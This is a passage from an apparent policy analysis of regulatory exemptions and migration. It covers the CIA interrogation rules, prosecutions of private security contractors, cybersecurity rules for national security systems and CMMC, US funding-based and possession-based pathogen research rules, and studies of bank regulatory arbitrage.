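Section 1045 exempts the FBI, the Department of Homeland Security and other federal law enforcement agencies. A June 2015 version in the Congressional Record (2015) had a narrower exemption that let these agencies continue using non-coercive techniques. Under the final text, the limits do not apply to their staff at all. An FBI agent who questioned a CIA prisoner would therefore be subject to the ban on cruel treatment but not to the manual. In a military prison, section 1002 of the 2005 Act would still require the agent to follow the manual. The FBI is not known to have used the exemption to coerce prisoners, and it had limited its involvement in the CIA programme because of the methods used there.

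Section 1045 also doesn't cover prisoners in foreign custody unless Americans effectively control them. Obama's 2009 order set up a task force to study transfers abroad, but the statute has no rule on them. The Associated Press reported in 2017 that US forces had questioned prisoners in Yemen at sites run by the United Arab Emirates. Former inmates said prisoners were tortured at these sites. American officials acknowledged the questioning but denied taking part in abuse or knowing about it. The report shows that Americans worked in prisons that the statute did not clearly cover, but not that they chose those prisons to avoid the statute.

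### Evidence of compliance

No public evidence shows that the CIA has reopened its prisons or used techniques outside the manual since 2009. This absence is only limited evidence of compliance, because Section 1045 requires no public report on compliance and the Red Cross normally keeps its findings confidential. It is still some evidence, because journalists exposed the earlier secret prisons within four years of their opening.

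The statute also seems to have constrained the first Trump administration. A draft executive order that the press obtained in January 2017, *Detention and Interrogation of Enemy Combatants*, would have revoked Obama's order and reinstated Bush's "to the extent permitted by law". It called section 1045 "a significant statutory barrier" to restarting the CIA programme and asked officials to recommend new legislation. Trump did not sign it. Opposition from his defense secretary, James Mattis, may have mattered as much as the statute, but the drafters clearly thought an order alone would not be enough to restart the programme. Section 1045 was still in the recent edition of the US Code reproduced in PolicyRisk's *Title 42, §2000dd–2*.

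CIA drone strikes in Pakistan increased in 2009 and 2010, and some critics argued that Obama's restrictions had led the CIA to kill suspects it would previously have captured. The restrictions were probably not the main cause, because the increase began in mid-2008, before his order, and by then the CIA had taken only two new prisoners in almost two years.

### Armed contractors and the courts

It was hard to find a court that could try the armed guards whom American companies supplied in Iraq. The US-led occupation authority had made contractors immune from Iraqi law, and most American criminal law does not apply abroad. The Military Extraterritorial Jurisdiction Act of 2000 let US courts try people who worked for or accompanied the armed forces overseas, if their offence would carry more than a year in prison at home. But the only contractors it covered were those working for the Defense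 Department. Some civilian interrogators at Abu Ghraib worked under a contract administered by the Interior Department, so the Act appeared not to cover them.

Congress amended the law in October 2004 to include other agencies' contractors, but only as far as their work supported the Defense Department's mission overseas. On 16 September 2007, guards from Blackwater, which protected American diplomats under a State Department contract, opened fire in Baghdad's Nisour Square and killed 17 Iraqis, by the Iraqi government's count. The guards' lawyers argued that the law did not cover them because protecting diplomats did not support the Defense Department's mission.

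A judge dismissed the case in 2009 because prosecutors had used statements that the guards had to give the State Department to keep their jobs. An appeals court revived it, and in 2014 a jury convicted one guard of murder and three of manslaughter. In 2017 the D.C. Circuit ruled that US courts had jurisdiction because the guards' work had supported the military's mission in Iraq, but it ordered a new trial for the man convicted of murder. The jury at that trial deadlocked, and a third jury convicted him of murder in December 2018. President Trump pardoned all four in December 2020.

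The ruling helps only where contractors support a military mission. An embassy guard in a country with no such mission could still fall outside the law. In October 2007, the House voted 389 to 30 for a bill to cover every agency's contractors near military operations, but the Senate did not pass it. Later proposals also failed, amid disagreement over whether to exempt intelligence work. The State Department had a practical reason to hire Blackwater, since it had too few guards of its own, and nobody has shown that it did so to escape the 2000 law.

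Prosecutors have sometimes used another law. David Passaro, a CIA contractor, beat an Afghan prisoner who died at a US base in 2003. A jury convicted him of assault under a law that covers certain American sites abroad. Bradbury said this kind of jurisdiction would not extend to the prisons the CIA proposed in 2007, so a site's location could determine whether prosecutors could bring an ordinary assault charge.

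Governments also tried to set an international standard. In September 2008, 17 states, including the United States and Iraq, agreed on the Montreux Document, which Switzerland and the Red Cross had promoted. It sets out states' existing legal duties when they hire private military companies, or when such companies operate or are based in their territory. It also recommends good practices, such as vetting staff and making sure courts can try serious crimes committed abroad. More than 50 states now support the document, but it is expressly non-binding, and the United States has still not fully closed its own jurisdictional gap.

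Contracts have given some of these standards more force. After the Montreux Document, companies and governments created a code of conduct for private security firms in 2010 and an association to oversee it in 2013. The State Department has required membership in that association for its main contract for protecting diplomats. A company that loses its membership can therefore lose the contract, although this does not give a court the power to try its guards.

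## Cybersecurity rules for civilian and national security systems

Congress closed most of the interrogation gap by making the CIA follow the military's manual. In cybersecurity, the US government kept separate rules for national security systems but required those rules to be at least as strict as the civilian ones. This narrowed an exemption that covers much the same systems as the exemption in OMB's AI memoranda.

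An intruder in a weapons network or a file of intelligence sources can do far more damage than one in a civilian benefits office. Weak security on an exempt system would therefore usually mean an h well above 1 in the formula for a partial rule's net benefit.

### Who oversees which systems

The Federal Information Security Modernization Act of 2014 (FISMA), as it appears in the U.S. Code's *Title 44—Public Printing and Documents*, divides authority over federal computer systems:

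- OMB sets security policy and oversees agencies' compliance.
- The Department of Homeland Security puts that policy into practice, mainly through the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA). It can issue binding directives to civilian agencies and search their systems for intruders without warning them.
- The defense secretary exercises OMB's policy powers over systems that the Defense Department or its contractors operate, if a breach would have a "debilitating impact" on the department's mission.
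- The Director of National Intelligence has the same powers over similar systems in the intelligence community.

CISA has no authority over national security systems, and OMB's authority over them is mostly limited to overseeing compliance with FISMA and reporting to Congress. A separate section of the U.S. Code, *National security systems*, makes each agency head responsible for protecting the agency's own systems. Agency heads must follow the standards for these systems "as directed by the President", so the President largely decides how strict the standards are.

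This left a gap in oversight of classified systems at civilian departments. CISA could not inspect a classified network at the Commerce Department, for example, and neither the defense secretary nor the Director of National Intelligence had authority over it.

### How the equivalence clause developed

President Biden signed Executive Order 14028 on 12 May 2021, a few months after the discovery that Russian hackers had entered several federal agencies through software from SolarWinds. The order, published in the Federal Register as *Improving the Nation's Cybersecurity* (2021), gave agencies 180 days to encrypt their data and adopt multifactor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity besides a password. Civilian agencies had to report their progress every 60 days, and any that missed the deadline had to explain why in writing.

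Section 9 of the order directed the defense secretary, acting through the director of the NSA, to adopt requirements for national security systems that "are equivalent to or exceed" the civilian ones. But the order's requirements would not apply to those systems until the President issued a separate memorandum, so the equivalence clause had no effect until Biden signed the White House's *National Security Memorandum/NSM-8* (2022), eight months after the order. Like the order, the memorandum allowed 180 days for encryption and multifactor authentication, so the deadline was November 2021 for civilian systems and July 2022 for national security systems.

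NSM-8 also dealt with later changes to the civilian rules, which could otherwise cause two initially equal sets of rules to diverge. It let the NSA's director, as "National Manager" for national security systems, issue binding directives much as CISA does for civilian agencies. When CISA issued a directive, the NSA had seven days after receiving notice to tell the White House whether it would adopt the same requirement, and why.

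Agency heads could grant exceptions for their own systems, but only for three kinds:

- systems that support military, intelligence or sensitive police work, if the requirement was impracticable or would harm national security
- systems whose link to the US government is secret, if compliance might reveal it
- systems bought for research on security flaws and kept off the agency's working networks

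The agency head had to explain to the NSA why the agency was accepting the risk, describe the effects of a breach, and attest that the agency was taking all practicable steps to reduce the risk. The NSA could not veto an exception. If it disagreed, it could only ask the agency head to report the dispute to the defense secretary and the Director of National Intelligence.

Congress put part of this system into law in December 2022. The law requires the NSA to set deadlines for intelligence agencies to meet its minimum requirements, and to update those requirements at least every two years. The heads of these agencies can still exempt systems, but the intelligence committees in Congress must receive a yearly report listing every exemption and the reason for it.

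### What NSPM-12 changed

President Trump replaced NSM-8 on 12 June 2026 with the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-12* (2026). It keeps the equivalence clause, setting requirements that are "equivalent to or exceed the cybersecurity requirements for other Federal Information Systems" in Executive Order 14306. That June 2025 order amended Biden's later cybersecurity policy, and its title refers to "Sustaining Select Efforts", so it did not keep everything. Under an equivalence clause, if a president relaxes the civilian rules, the minimum for national security systems falls too.

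NSPM-12 adds a second minimum, however. National security systems must meet or exceed the standards of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the civilian agency that writes federal security standards, unless the Committee on National Security Systems (CNSS) "provides otherwise". The committee also shares responsibility for the AI policy under NSPM-11. The NIST standards now apply by default, whereas the new requirements in 2021 did not cover national security systems until the President acted.

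The committee has four members, who represent the Defense Department, the Director of National Intelligence, OMB and the NSA. A member of the National Security Council staff chairs it. Agencies must obey its directives. The committee now holds the power to depart from NIST's standards, whereas NSM-8 let each agency head make exceptions. This is an improvement, because an agency can no longer exempt itself just by notifying the NSA. But three of the four members come from the defence and intelligence agencies that own most of these systems. Intelligence agencies also keep their exemption power under the 2022 law, and NSPM-12 forbids any measure that would "impede the conduct or support" of military or intelligence activities, a phrase an agency could interpret very broadly.

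NSPM-12 reduces the NSA's authority in one respect, although HSToday's *Trump Signs NSPM-12, Overhauling Cybersecurity Rules for National Security Systems* describes the memorandum as expanding it. Under NSM-8, the NSA director could already issue emergency directives to any agency with a national security system, including a system run by a contractor, and NSPM-12 keeps that power. NSM-8 also let the director issue standing directives, but NSPM-12 transfers that power to the committee.

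OMB, with help from NSA staff, now oversees compliance for national security systems at civilian departments. This deals with the Commerce Department problem. Defence and intelligence officials oversee compliance at their own agencies. The NSA, which assesses security across the government, must tell an agency's chief information officer before examining a system, while CISA can search civilian systems unannounced.

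### Whether agencies relabelled systems

An agency could have escaped CISA's directives by declaring an ordinary system to be a national security system, though there is no public evidence that any agency did so for this reason. NSM-8 lets the NSA question an agency's decision, apparently in case a system is wrongly labelled. Agencies also have less reason to relabel a system because the two sets of rules are meant to impose the same duties.

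NSPM-12 makes relabelling easier to detect. Each agency must keep a yearly inventory and tell the NSA how many of its information systems are national security systems and how many are not. A sudden rise in the national security share would give the NSA a reason to ask questions. OMB's AI inventories can't provide this check because they cover only civilian systems.

### Audits of the results

Equal rules help only to the extent that agencies follow them. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, reported in December 2023 that 20 of 23 civilian agencies had not met the requirements for logging activity on their systems that followed from Executive Order 14028. Investigators need these logs to find out what an intruder did. A national security system that only matched most civilian agencies would therefore still have fallen short of those requirements.

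GAO also looked at the Pentagon's own systems for sensitive unclassified information. In May 2022 it found that the department had met between 70% and 79% of the security requirements it was preparing to enforce on its contractors.

Neither audit tested whether NSM-8 made national security systems safer. That would require comparing their security before and after 2022, and much of the evidence is secret. The yearly reports on intelligence agencies' exemptions, for example, can be classified. The public record shows that the government narrowed the gap in the rules, but gives little indication of how much this reduced the difference in security.

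### Contractors and their suppliers

NSPM-12 applies directly to contractors that operate a national security system for an agency (National Law Review, *New Presidential Memorandum Imposes Sweeping Cybersecurity Requirements on National Security Systems*, 2026). Far more companies, such as a machine shop with drawings of a missile part, keep government information on their own computers. Since the end of 2017, Pentagon contractors with sensitive information of this kind have had to follow a NIST standard, Special Publication 800-171, but they mostly judged their own compliance.

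The Pentagon's inspector general found in 2019 that contractors were not consistently using required protections such as multifactor authentication and strong passwords. In 2021 the contractor MORSECORP scored its own cybersecurity at 104 out of a possible 110. A consultant later put the score at −142, and the company did not correct its official score for almost a year. In 2025 MORSECORP agreed to pay $4.6 million to settle the government's claims.

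The Pentagon's Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC) makes a contractor's eligibility for a contract depend on an assessment at one of three levels.

| Level | Information on the contractor's systems | Requirements | Assessor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Non-public contract information | 15 basic controls | The contractor |
| 2 | Controlled unclassified information, which is sensitive but not secret | All 110 requirements of the NIST standard | The contractor or an accredited outside firm, depending on the contract |
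| 3 | Controlled unclassified information in the most sensitive programmes | Level 2 plus requirements from a stricter NIST standard | The government |

A flow-down clause extends these duties to subcontractors. If a missile manufacturer sends controlled drawings to a machine shop, the shop needs at least a Level 2 self-assessment, or an outside assessment if the manufacturer's own contract requires one. If the shop shares the drawings with its own subcontractor, it must pass the duty on. Ordinary off-the-shelf products, such as standard bolts, are exempt. The manufacturer must confirm the shop's status before hiring it, but it cannot look up the shop's record in the Pentagon's database, so it must rely on what the shop provides. CMMC covers only Defense Department contracts, so a company that works solely for the CIA does not need it.

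Greenberg Traurig's *Recapping CMMC Level 2 Considerations for Government Contractors* (2025) sets out the original CMMC schedule. Self-assessments began on 10 November 2025, and outside assessments for Level 2 were to follow a year later. Level 3 would start in the third year, and the programme would cover all relevant contracts in the fourth. A contractor with a few unmet requirements could receive conditional status but had to fix them within 180 days.

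In July 2026, the Pentagon suspended the second phase of its cybersecurity certification program, which was due to require outside certification from November, but kept self-assessments, as Wakeman (2026) reports in *Pentagon halts Phase 2 of cybersecurity certification program, launches 60-day ‘reform’ review*. Government research had suggested that the requirement would drive many companies out of defence work, according to SC Media's *Pentagon suspends CMMC phase 2 cybersecurity requirements* (2026). Their departure would count as migration only if less secure suppliers outside the rule took over the work.

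Few companies were ready. Infonaligy's *CMMC Level 2 Assessment Bottleneck* counts about 1,042 organisations with a completed Level 2 certification in early 2026, or 1.4% of the roughly 76,598 that would need one. The number had more than doubled since late October 2025, when NSF's *Is Your Supply Chain Ready for CMMC Level 2* put it at 431.

A shortage of assessors was only part of the problem. ISI Defense's *CMMC Bottleneck* reports 125 certifications in February, when assessors had capacity for 1,496. At February's pace, certifying the remaining companies would take about 50 years, and even at full capacity it would take more than four. ISI Defense, which sells compliance services, blames contractors' lack of readiness. Some contractors may instead have put off paying for an assessment until it was required.

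The underlying duties still apply, and the Pentagon says it will enforce them through self-assessments and some evaluations by government staff. Its request for comments drew more than 1,100 responses, over half of which supported the pause, according to SC Media's *Pentagon weighs CMMC reforms after industry feedback* (2026). By late October, its task force had outlined several short- and medium-term changes, according to Federal News Network's *RFI offers path forward for DoD with CMMC* (2026).

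Small companies' complaint about cost is fair, but the pause again leaves contractors to judge their own compliance, which is the weakness CMMC was meant to fix. *Contractors' CMMC Confidence Rises as Ability to Prove It Falls Behind* (Kovacs, 2026) describes two industry surveys in which contractors were more confident of their compliance than their evidence justified. MeriTalk's *DIB Organizations Continue CMMC Efforts Despite Phase 2 Pause* reports a more encouraging survey, in which most respondents were continuing towards Level 2 or had already reached it. That survey came from Redspin, a company that sells CMMC assessments, and its respondents may be more committed to compliance than the average small contractor.

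### Why the AI clause is weaker

The White House used softer language for AI in NSPM-11, a week before Trump signed NSPM-12. The stronger wording had been in use since 2021, so the White House probably softened it deliberately.

| Question | Cybersecurity under NSPM-12 | AI under NSPM-11 |
|---|---|---|
| How close must the rules be to the civilian ones? | "Equivalent to or exceed" | "Maximize consistency", but only "to the extent appropriate" |
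| What applies if the committee issues nothing? | NIST's standards | General principles |
| Who can depart from the civilian rules? | The committee, and intelligence agency heads under the 2022 law | The committee and OMB, when they write the policy |
| Who checks compliance? | OMB for civilian departments, defence and intelligence officials for their own agencies | The policy has to settle this |

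Requiring "consistency" with the civilian rule also excludes both stricter and weaker rules, while "equivalent to or exceed" excludes only weaker ones.

There are practical reasons to be cautious about copying the cybersecurity clause. Security controls do much the same job everywhere. An inspector can test multifactor authentication by trying to log in with only a password, and the result means the same thing at the CIA as at a benefits office. GovDataHosting's *CMMC Phase 2 Starts November 10* notes that assessors break Level 2's 110 requirements into 320 objectives. Agencies also want to keep intruders out, so security rules mostly require actions that serve the agencies' own interests.

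Rules on acceptable AI use may forbid something an agency wants to do, and the civilian versions often make no sense in secret work. M-25-21 lets people appeal some AI-assisted decisions, but a suspected spy can't appeal a face match without learning about the investigation. A lawyer with security clearance could review the match on the suspect's behalf. An inspector would have to judge whether this protects the suspect as well as an appeal would, because no test can settle it.

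Other AI duties are much closer to security controls. An agency can measure a tool's error rate before using it, keep logs, list the tool in a classified inventory and have someone outside the project review the results. NSPM-11 ordered defence and intelligence officials to submit standard methods for testing AI by early October 2026. The government could require "equivalent or stricter" testing for national security AI without first deciding what should replace an appeal.

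## Research safety rules tied to government funding

US research safety rules often depend on government funding, much as the Pentagon can require cybersecurity from a machine shop because it buys the shop's parts. An agency attaches a safety duty to a grant, so the duty doesn't apply to a laboratory that takes no federal money. Such a *funding-based duty* differs from a *possession-based duty*, which applies to anyone who holds a dangerous material, regardless of who funds the work.

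### How the Common Rule spread

In 1966 the US Surgeon General told institutions seeking Public Health Service grants to have a committee review any research on people in advance. The Public Health Service was then running a study in Tuskegee, Alabama, in which doctors observed about 400 Black men with syphilis for decades and withheld treatment. The press exposed the study in 1972. Two years later Congress passed the National Research Act, and the department that is now Health and Human Services (HHS) turned its grant policy into regulations. The regulations bound only that department and the researchers it funded. A scientist funded by another agency followed that agency's rules, if it had any.

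In 1981, a presidential commission recommended that every agency adopt the HHS rules, but this took ten years. In June 1991, fifteen departments and agencies issued the same core text, known as the Common Rule. It requires an ethics committee, called an institutional review board, to approve most studies on people and generally requires researchers to obtain informed consent. Each agency enforces its own copy, but researchers can no longer find a laxer standard by applying to another of the fifteen.

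Executive Order 12333, which President Reagan signed in December 1981, applies the same standard to the CIA. Section 2.10 prohibits intelligence agencies from sponsoring, contracting for or conducting research on people except under HHS guidelines. The rule stems from MKULTRA, a programme in which the CIA tested LSD and other drugs, sometimes on people who did not know it. The CIA had used about 80 outside institutions, including 44 colleges and universities, and hid its role from many of them by paying through front organisations. Because the order covers contracted research, the agency may not avoid the guidelines by hiring someone else to do the work.

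This arrangement is much tighter than OMB's AI memorandum M-25-21, which exempts intelligence agencies from its minimum practices. Here, a civilian health department writes the standard and the CIA has to follow it. But the order covers only research. A 2017 revision of the Common Rule excludes "authorized operational activities" that support intelligence, defence and other national security missions, and lets each agency decide which activities qualify. The line between research and operations was already in dispute in 2010, when Physicians for Human Rights alleged that CIA medical staff had in effect experimented on prisoners by recording how they responded to harsh interrogation. The CIA denied doing research on any detainee.

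### Privately funded studies of people

The Common Rule applies to research that a federal agency conducts or supports. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has similar rules for trials of drugs, medical devices and other products it regulates, and those apply whoever pays. A private study that involves no such product can fall outside both.

For a week in January 2012, Facebook ran an experiment that changed what 689,003 users saw in their news feeds, to find out whether seeing fewer cheerful or gloomy posts from friends would affect what they wrote. A Cornell University researcher helped design the study, but Cornell's review board decided it did not need to review the work because Facebook had run the experiment and he had received only the results. The journal that published the study later added an expression of concern, though it acknowledged that a private company had no obligation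 to follow the Common Rule. Facebook used a gap in the rule's coverage, but the research had not moved there to avoid the rule, since the company already experimented on its users for business reasons.

In 2015 the government proposed extending the Common Rule to all clinical trials at institutions with federal funding for research on people, whoever paid for the trial. It dropped the idea from the final rule in 2017. A 2002 Maryland law goes further than the proposal by requiring all research on people to follow the federal standard.

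Rules that cover an activity regardless of who funds it still apply only within a country's borders. Kaiser Health News reported in 2017 that William Halford, an American university scientist, had tested a live herpes vaccine on about 20 people on the Caribbean island of St Kitts in 2016. Most were Americans who flew in for the injections. His private company ran the trial without oversight from the FDA or a review board. The travel makes little sense except as a way to avoid American oversight, so the case is strong evidence that research can move abroad to escape rules, but it is only one small trial.

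### From the 2014 pause to the 2025 order

Gain-of-function research gives a pathogen new abilities. It is contested when it may make the pathogen more transmissible or deadly. Researchers do these experiments to learn which natural strains could cause a pandemic, or to test vaccines and drugs. The danger is that an altered pathogen escapes or that someone copies the method.

| Policy | Whom it bound | What it did |
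|---|---|---|
| October 2014 pause | Researchers seeking federal money for work on influenza, SARS and MERS viruses | Stopped new funding for experiments likely to make these viruses more dangerous or transmissible in mammals |
| December 2017 review framework | HHS and applicants for its money | Ended the pause and sent the riskiest proposals to an HHS panel before funding |
| May 2024 policy | Recipients of federal research money | Would have widened the range of experiments needing special review from May 2025 |
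| May 2025 executive order | Funding agencies and, through grant terms, recipients | Ordered an end to some foreign funding and a suspension of other dangerous work |

The government asked privately funded laboratories to join the 2014 pause voluntarily. Even for federally funded ones, the pause was incomplete. Francis Collins, then director of the National Institutes of Health (NIH), said in 2017 that it had halted 21 projects and that NIH had since made exceptions for ten of them.

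The 2024 policy never took effect. Institutions had prepared for it to begin on 6 May 2025, but President Trump signed the new order on 5 May, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Recent Executive Actions Related to Gain-of-Function Research and Laboratory Biosafety*. The White House's *Improving the Safety and Security of Biological Research* (2025) told agencies to stop funding dangerous gain-of-function work in countries of concern, such as China, and in countries with inadequate oversight. It also told them to suspend such work elsewhere until a new policy was ready. According to the University of Maine, NIH applied this to "unfunded collaborations" as well, so a grant recipient could not keep a project going by removing the NIH money.

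### The position since July 2026

The replacement came more than ten months late. The U.S. government's *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) bans federal funding for seven kinds of dangerous experiment, including those that make a pathogen spread more easily or revive an extinct one, if the work could do serious harm to society. An independent board has to review borderline projects and confirm that they fall outside the ban. How far the policy reaches depends on the laboratory's relationship with the government:

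- If federal money pays for the experiment, the ban applies in full.
- If a university receives federal life sciences money but someone else pays for the experiment, the university must identify the work and report it to its main federal funder every year. The policy "strongly encourages" plans to prevent such work but does not require them.
- If a laboratory receives no federal money, it has no duty. The government encourages it to adopt equivalent oversight and warns that failure to do so may count against it if it later seeks a grant or contract.

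The second group may face a stricter rule, because the 2025 order also requires agencies to make recipients certify that they do not "operate, participate in, or fund" dangerous gain-of-function research. The sentence is badly drafted and could cover either all such research or only work abroad, so universities will have to see which reading the agencies adopt. The July policy omits this certification from its list of award terms, but the order is still in force.

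The policy has no exemption for defence or intelligence agencies. A project critical to national security goes to the same board as other projects, but it can get a review within 30 days instead of the normal target of 90.

A laboratory that breaks the rules can lose its grants and become ineligible for federal life sciences money for up to five years. Neither penalty would matter to a company that has never had a grant. According to a footnote in the policy, stopping all such research in the United States would require a new statute. The 2025 order had called for a strategy for privately funded work by early November 2025, with draft legislation for any legal powers the government lacked. In July 2026 the government was still promising that a working group would explore the subject.

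For now, the older suspension is the main restriction. NIH's *Biosafety and Biosecurity Policy* states that projects already identified as potentially dangerous remain paused until NIH sets its own requirements. Huxiu's *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026) reports that 40 projects were suspended in 2025, about half of them on tuberculosis. Funding agencies had until 17 November to issue guidance. Harvard Medical School's *Immediate*, a running list of policy changes with entries up to 16 November, still showed institutions waiting for it, and no NIH guidance is known to have followed.

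SEJ's *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews* reports that Marc Lipsitch, an epidemiologist who has long wanted tighter controls, thinks agencies could apply the policy in ways that range "from too permissive to too restrictive". The tuberculosis projects show the danger of being too restrictive, since tuberculosis spreads slowly and doctors can treat it. Allen Segal of the microbiologists' society ASM told CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration* that the country should invest in safe facilities and training instead of risking a ban on research to detect and treat illness. His objection has some force against a funding ban in particular, because such a ban stops supervised projects first and leaves unsupervised ones alone.

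### The subaward to Wuhan

Funding conditions can impose duties on recipients abroad whom a country's ordinary regulations can't reach. In 2014 NIH gave EcoHealth Alliance, a New York nonprofit, a grant to study bat coronaviruses. EcoHealth passed about $600,000 of it to the Wuhan Institute of Virology through a subaward, in which a grant recipient pays another organisation to do part of the work. NIH had no direct agreement with the institute for this work. Federal grant rules made EcoHealth responsible for passing on the grant's terms, monitoring the work and securing access to the institute's records.

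NIH decided in 2016 that the planned experiments fell outside the funding pause, but it required EcoHealth to stop the experiments and notify NIH immediately if an altered virus grew more than ten times as well as the original. In October 2021 NIH said that EcoHealth had failed to promptly report an experiment in which mice infected with an altered virus became sicker than those given the original. EcoHealth replied that it had reported the data in 2018 and that the result did not meet the threshold. Its progress report for the grant's fifth year had reached NIH almost two years late.

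The laboratory notebooks might have helped settle this. NIH asked EcoHealth for them in November 2021, but EcoHealth had no copies, and the institute did not hand them over. HHS's inspector general concluded in January 2023 that neither NIH nor EcoHealth had monitored the work effectively. HHS later barred the institute from federal funding for ten years and EcoHealth for five. The grant is famous because of the dispute over how COVID-19 began, but the weakness in the contract matters however that dispute is resolved. NIH could put pressure on the institute only by withholding future American funding, so once the institute could do without that money, nobody could force it to hand over the notebooks.

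In 2024, NIH began requiring foreign subrecipients to give the main recipient access to copies of their notebooks and data at least once a year. Harvard Medical School describes a newer structure, in force since September 2025, in which the main applicant must be American but each foreign partner has its own award linked to the main one. NIH can therefore set terms for the foreign laboratory directly and notice sooner if reports stop arriving, but it still has no power to search a laboratory abroad.

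### Rules that follow the pathogen

The Federal Select Agent Program applies to anyone in the United States who possesses a listed pathogen or toxin, with or without a grant. Congress first regulated transfers of these agents in 1996, after an Ohio man obtained plague bacteria by mail order. It extended the law to possession and use after someone mailed anthrax spores to journalists and senators in 2001. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) and the Department of Agriculture run the programme, and their list of several dozen agents includes the Ebola virus and the bacterium that causes anthrax.

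A laboratory must register before it acquires a listed agent, stating what it will hold, where, and for what work. The FBI checks the background of everyone who will have access. Inspectors visit before registration and again when it comes up for renewal, at least every three years, and they can also arrive unannounced. The laboratory has to keep an inventory, get approval for each transfer, and report any theft, loss or release immediately. Some experiments need separate permission, such as making an agent resistant to a drug that doctors use against it. Unregistered possession can lead to prison. (A hospital that finds a listed agent in a patient's sample does not have to register if it reports the finding and promptly destroys the sample or transfers it to a registered laboratory.)

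| Laboratory | July 2026 funding policy | Select Agent Program |
|---|---|---|
| US university with federal grants, running a privately funded experiment | Must report it | Must register if the agent is listed |
| US company with no federal money | Encouraged to adopt equivalent oversight | Must register if the agent is listed |
| Foreign laboratory on a US grant | Bound through the grant | Not bound |
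| Foreign laboratory with no US money | Not bound | Not bound |
| Any laboratory working on an unlisted pathogen | Depends on funding and the experiment | Not bound |

Funding conditions can usefully extend American rules on possessing select agents to laboratories abroad. NIH grant terms have required foreign laboratories to show that their safeguards are equivalent to American ones before they spend NIH money on a select agent.

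The list is the programme's main weakness at home. Officials must review it at least every two years, but a new or altered pathogen can be dangerous before they add it. The virus that causes COVID-19 has never been on the list, though in 2021 the CDC added versions deliberately engineered to carry genes that make the original SARS virus more harmful. A live agent can also fall outside the rules if a laboratory wrongly believes it is dead. In 2015 the Defense Department discovered that an Army laboratory in Utah had for years sent out live anthrax that it believed it had killed. Nearly 200 laboratories received the samples, and many had not needed to register because the programme does not cover dead bacteria.

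Some private laboratories fall outside both systems. In December 2022 a code enforcement officer in Reedley, California, noticed a garden hose running into a supposedly empty warehouse and found an unlicensed laboratory inside. Containers were labelled with the names of pathogens such as HIV and malaria. The CDC reported no sign of select agents, though a House committee later criticised the agency for not testing the samples. The operator had no known federal research grant, so the funding policies did not apply either.

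Even basic biosafety rules can depend on who funds the research. NIH (2026) describes its rules for genetic engineering as a condition of award for the institutions it supports. These rules include local safety committees and accident reports. NIH's draft replacement would extend them to natural pathogens that cause human disease, but still only at those institutions. Federal officials may therefore never learn of an accident in a wholly private laboratory, which suggests an h above 1 for any work that moves to one.

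### Using suppliers to reach private buyers

A laboratory can build some viruses from synthetic DNA it has ordered, without obtaining a sample of the virus. A White House policy of 5 November 2026 will require recipients of federal life sciences funding, and their subrecipients, to buy synthetic DNA and RNA only from certified suppliers. These suppliers must check every customer and screen each order of 50 or more genetic letters for dangerous sequences. According to Harvard Medical School's list, NIH-funded buyers must comply by 13 July 2027, and the deadline for machines that make DNA in the laboratory is three months later.

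The certified companies may well screen their private customers too, because running two systems would be awkward. If so, a rule tied to federal funding would also protect against buyers who receive none. But the Nuclear Threat Initiative's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* points out that nothing requires this, and that suppliers with only private customers have little reason to pay for screening, so a buyer who wants to avoid questions can look for one of them. The organisation wants Congress to reconcile two pending bills, S. 3741 and H.R. 10197, into a law that covers every supplier. Major American DNA companies support such a law, which would stop competitors from undercutting them by skipping the checks.

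### Whether pathogen research moved

Nobody has counted the pathogen experiments that moved to private or foreign laboratories because of the US funding rules. The evidence is anecdotal. The best-known cases show that risky work happens outside the rules, but not that it moved there because of them.

In 2022, for instance, Boston University researchers put the spike protein of the Omicron variant on an early strain of the COVID-19 virus. The resulting virus killed eight of ten infected mice. NIH asked why it had not heard about the experiment beforehand. The university answered that it had paid for the experiment itself and had used NIH money only to develop tools for it. Its own safety committee and Boston's public health authority had approved the research, and the city's approval did not depend on federal funding. There is no sign that the university used its own money to avoid federal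 review.

In another example, a team at the University of Alberta in Canada built horsepox, a relative of smallpox, from DNA it had ordered by post. Tonix, an American company, helped pay for the work because it wanted a vaccine. The research had private funding and took place outside the United States, but it had not moved there from the United States, because the scientist who led it already worked in Alberta.

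There are better data on the Select Agent Program. Dias and colleagues (2010), in *Effects of the USA PATRIOT Act and the 2002 Bioterrorism Preparedness Act on select agent research in the United States*, studied publications on anthrax and Ebola before and after Congress tightened the law. More researchers published on both after 2002, when federal biodefence funding was also rising fast. Collaboration with foreign scientists grew for Ebola but shrank for some anthrax work. The clearest loss was in efficiency, as each million dollars of funding produced between a fifth and a half as many papers as before. Publication counts miss secret or unpublished work, but they show no sign of research generally moving abroad.

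Leakage from the funding rules is probably low too, because dangerous pathogen work needs expensive laboratories and few private sponsors want to pay for it. The July 2026 policy may produce the first measurements of this leakage, since universities must now report such work when someone other than the government funds it. But agencies may treat those reports as confidential business information, and laboratories with no federal money do not have to file them.

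## Bank rules and carbon caps, where migration has been measured

Pathogen experiments are hard to count, but banks report their loans and large factories report their emissions. Economists have used these records to estimate how much activity shifts when a rule binds only some banks or factories.

### Lending to countries with lighter rules

Houston, Lin and Ma (2012), in *Regulatory Arbitrage and International Bank Flows*, studied how much banks from 26 countries lent to and invested in 120 countries between 1996 and 2007. They measured how strict each country's rules were using three worldwide surveys of regulators, which covered topics such as how much capital banks had to hold and whether they could own non-financial companies. They compared pairs of countries, controlling for wealth, size, distance, language, legal institutions and any other country traits that stayed constant over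 the period.

Banks moved money to countries with lighter rules. Other things being equal, foreign banks' claims on the country with the fewest restrictions on banking activities grew 2.25 percentage points a year faster than their claims on the country with the most, a large difference when average growth was 2.89% a year. This effect was stronger for countries that protected property and creditors well, since even banks seeking lighter rules need courts that will make borrowers repay.

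The main weakness is that bank flows may also influence the rules, for instance if a country relaxes them because money is leaving. Houston and colleagues concede this and tried to get around it by using factors, including latitude and ethnic diversity, that should affect a country's bank flows only through its rules. Latitude probably affects lending in other ways too, so the study strongly supports inferring migration but does not quite document it. The study also gives no leakage rate, because it measured how fast foreign claims grew and not how much lending banks gave up at home.

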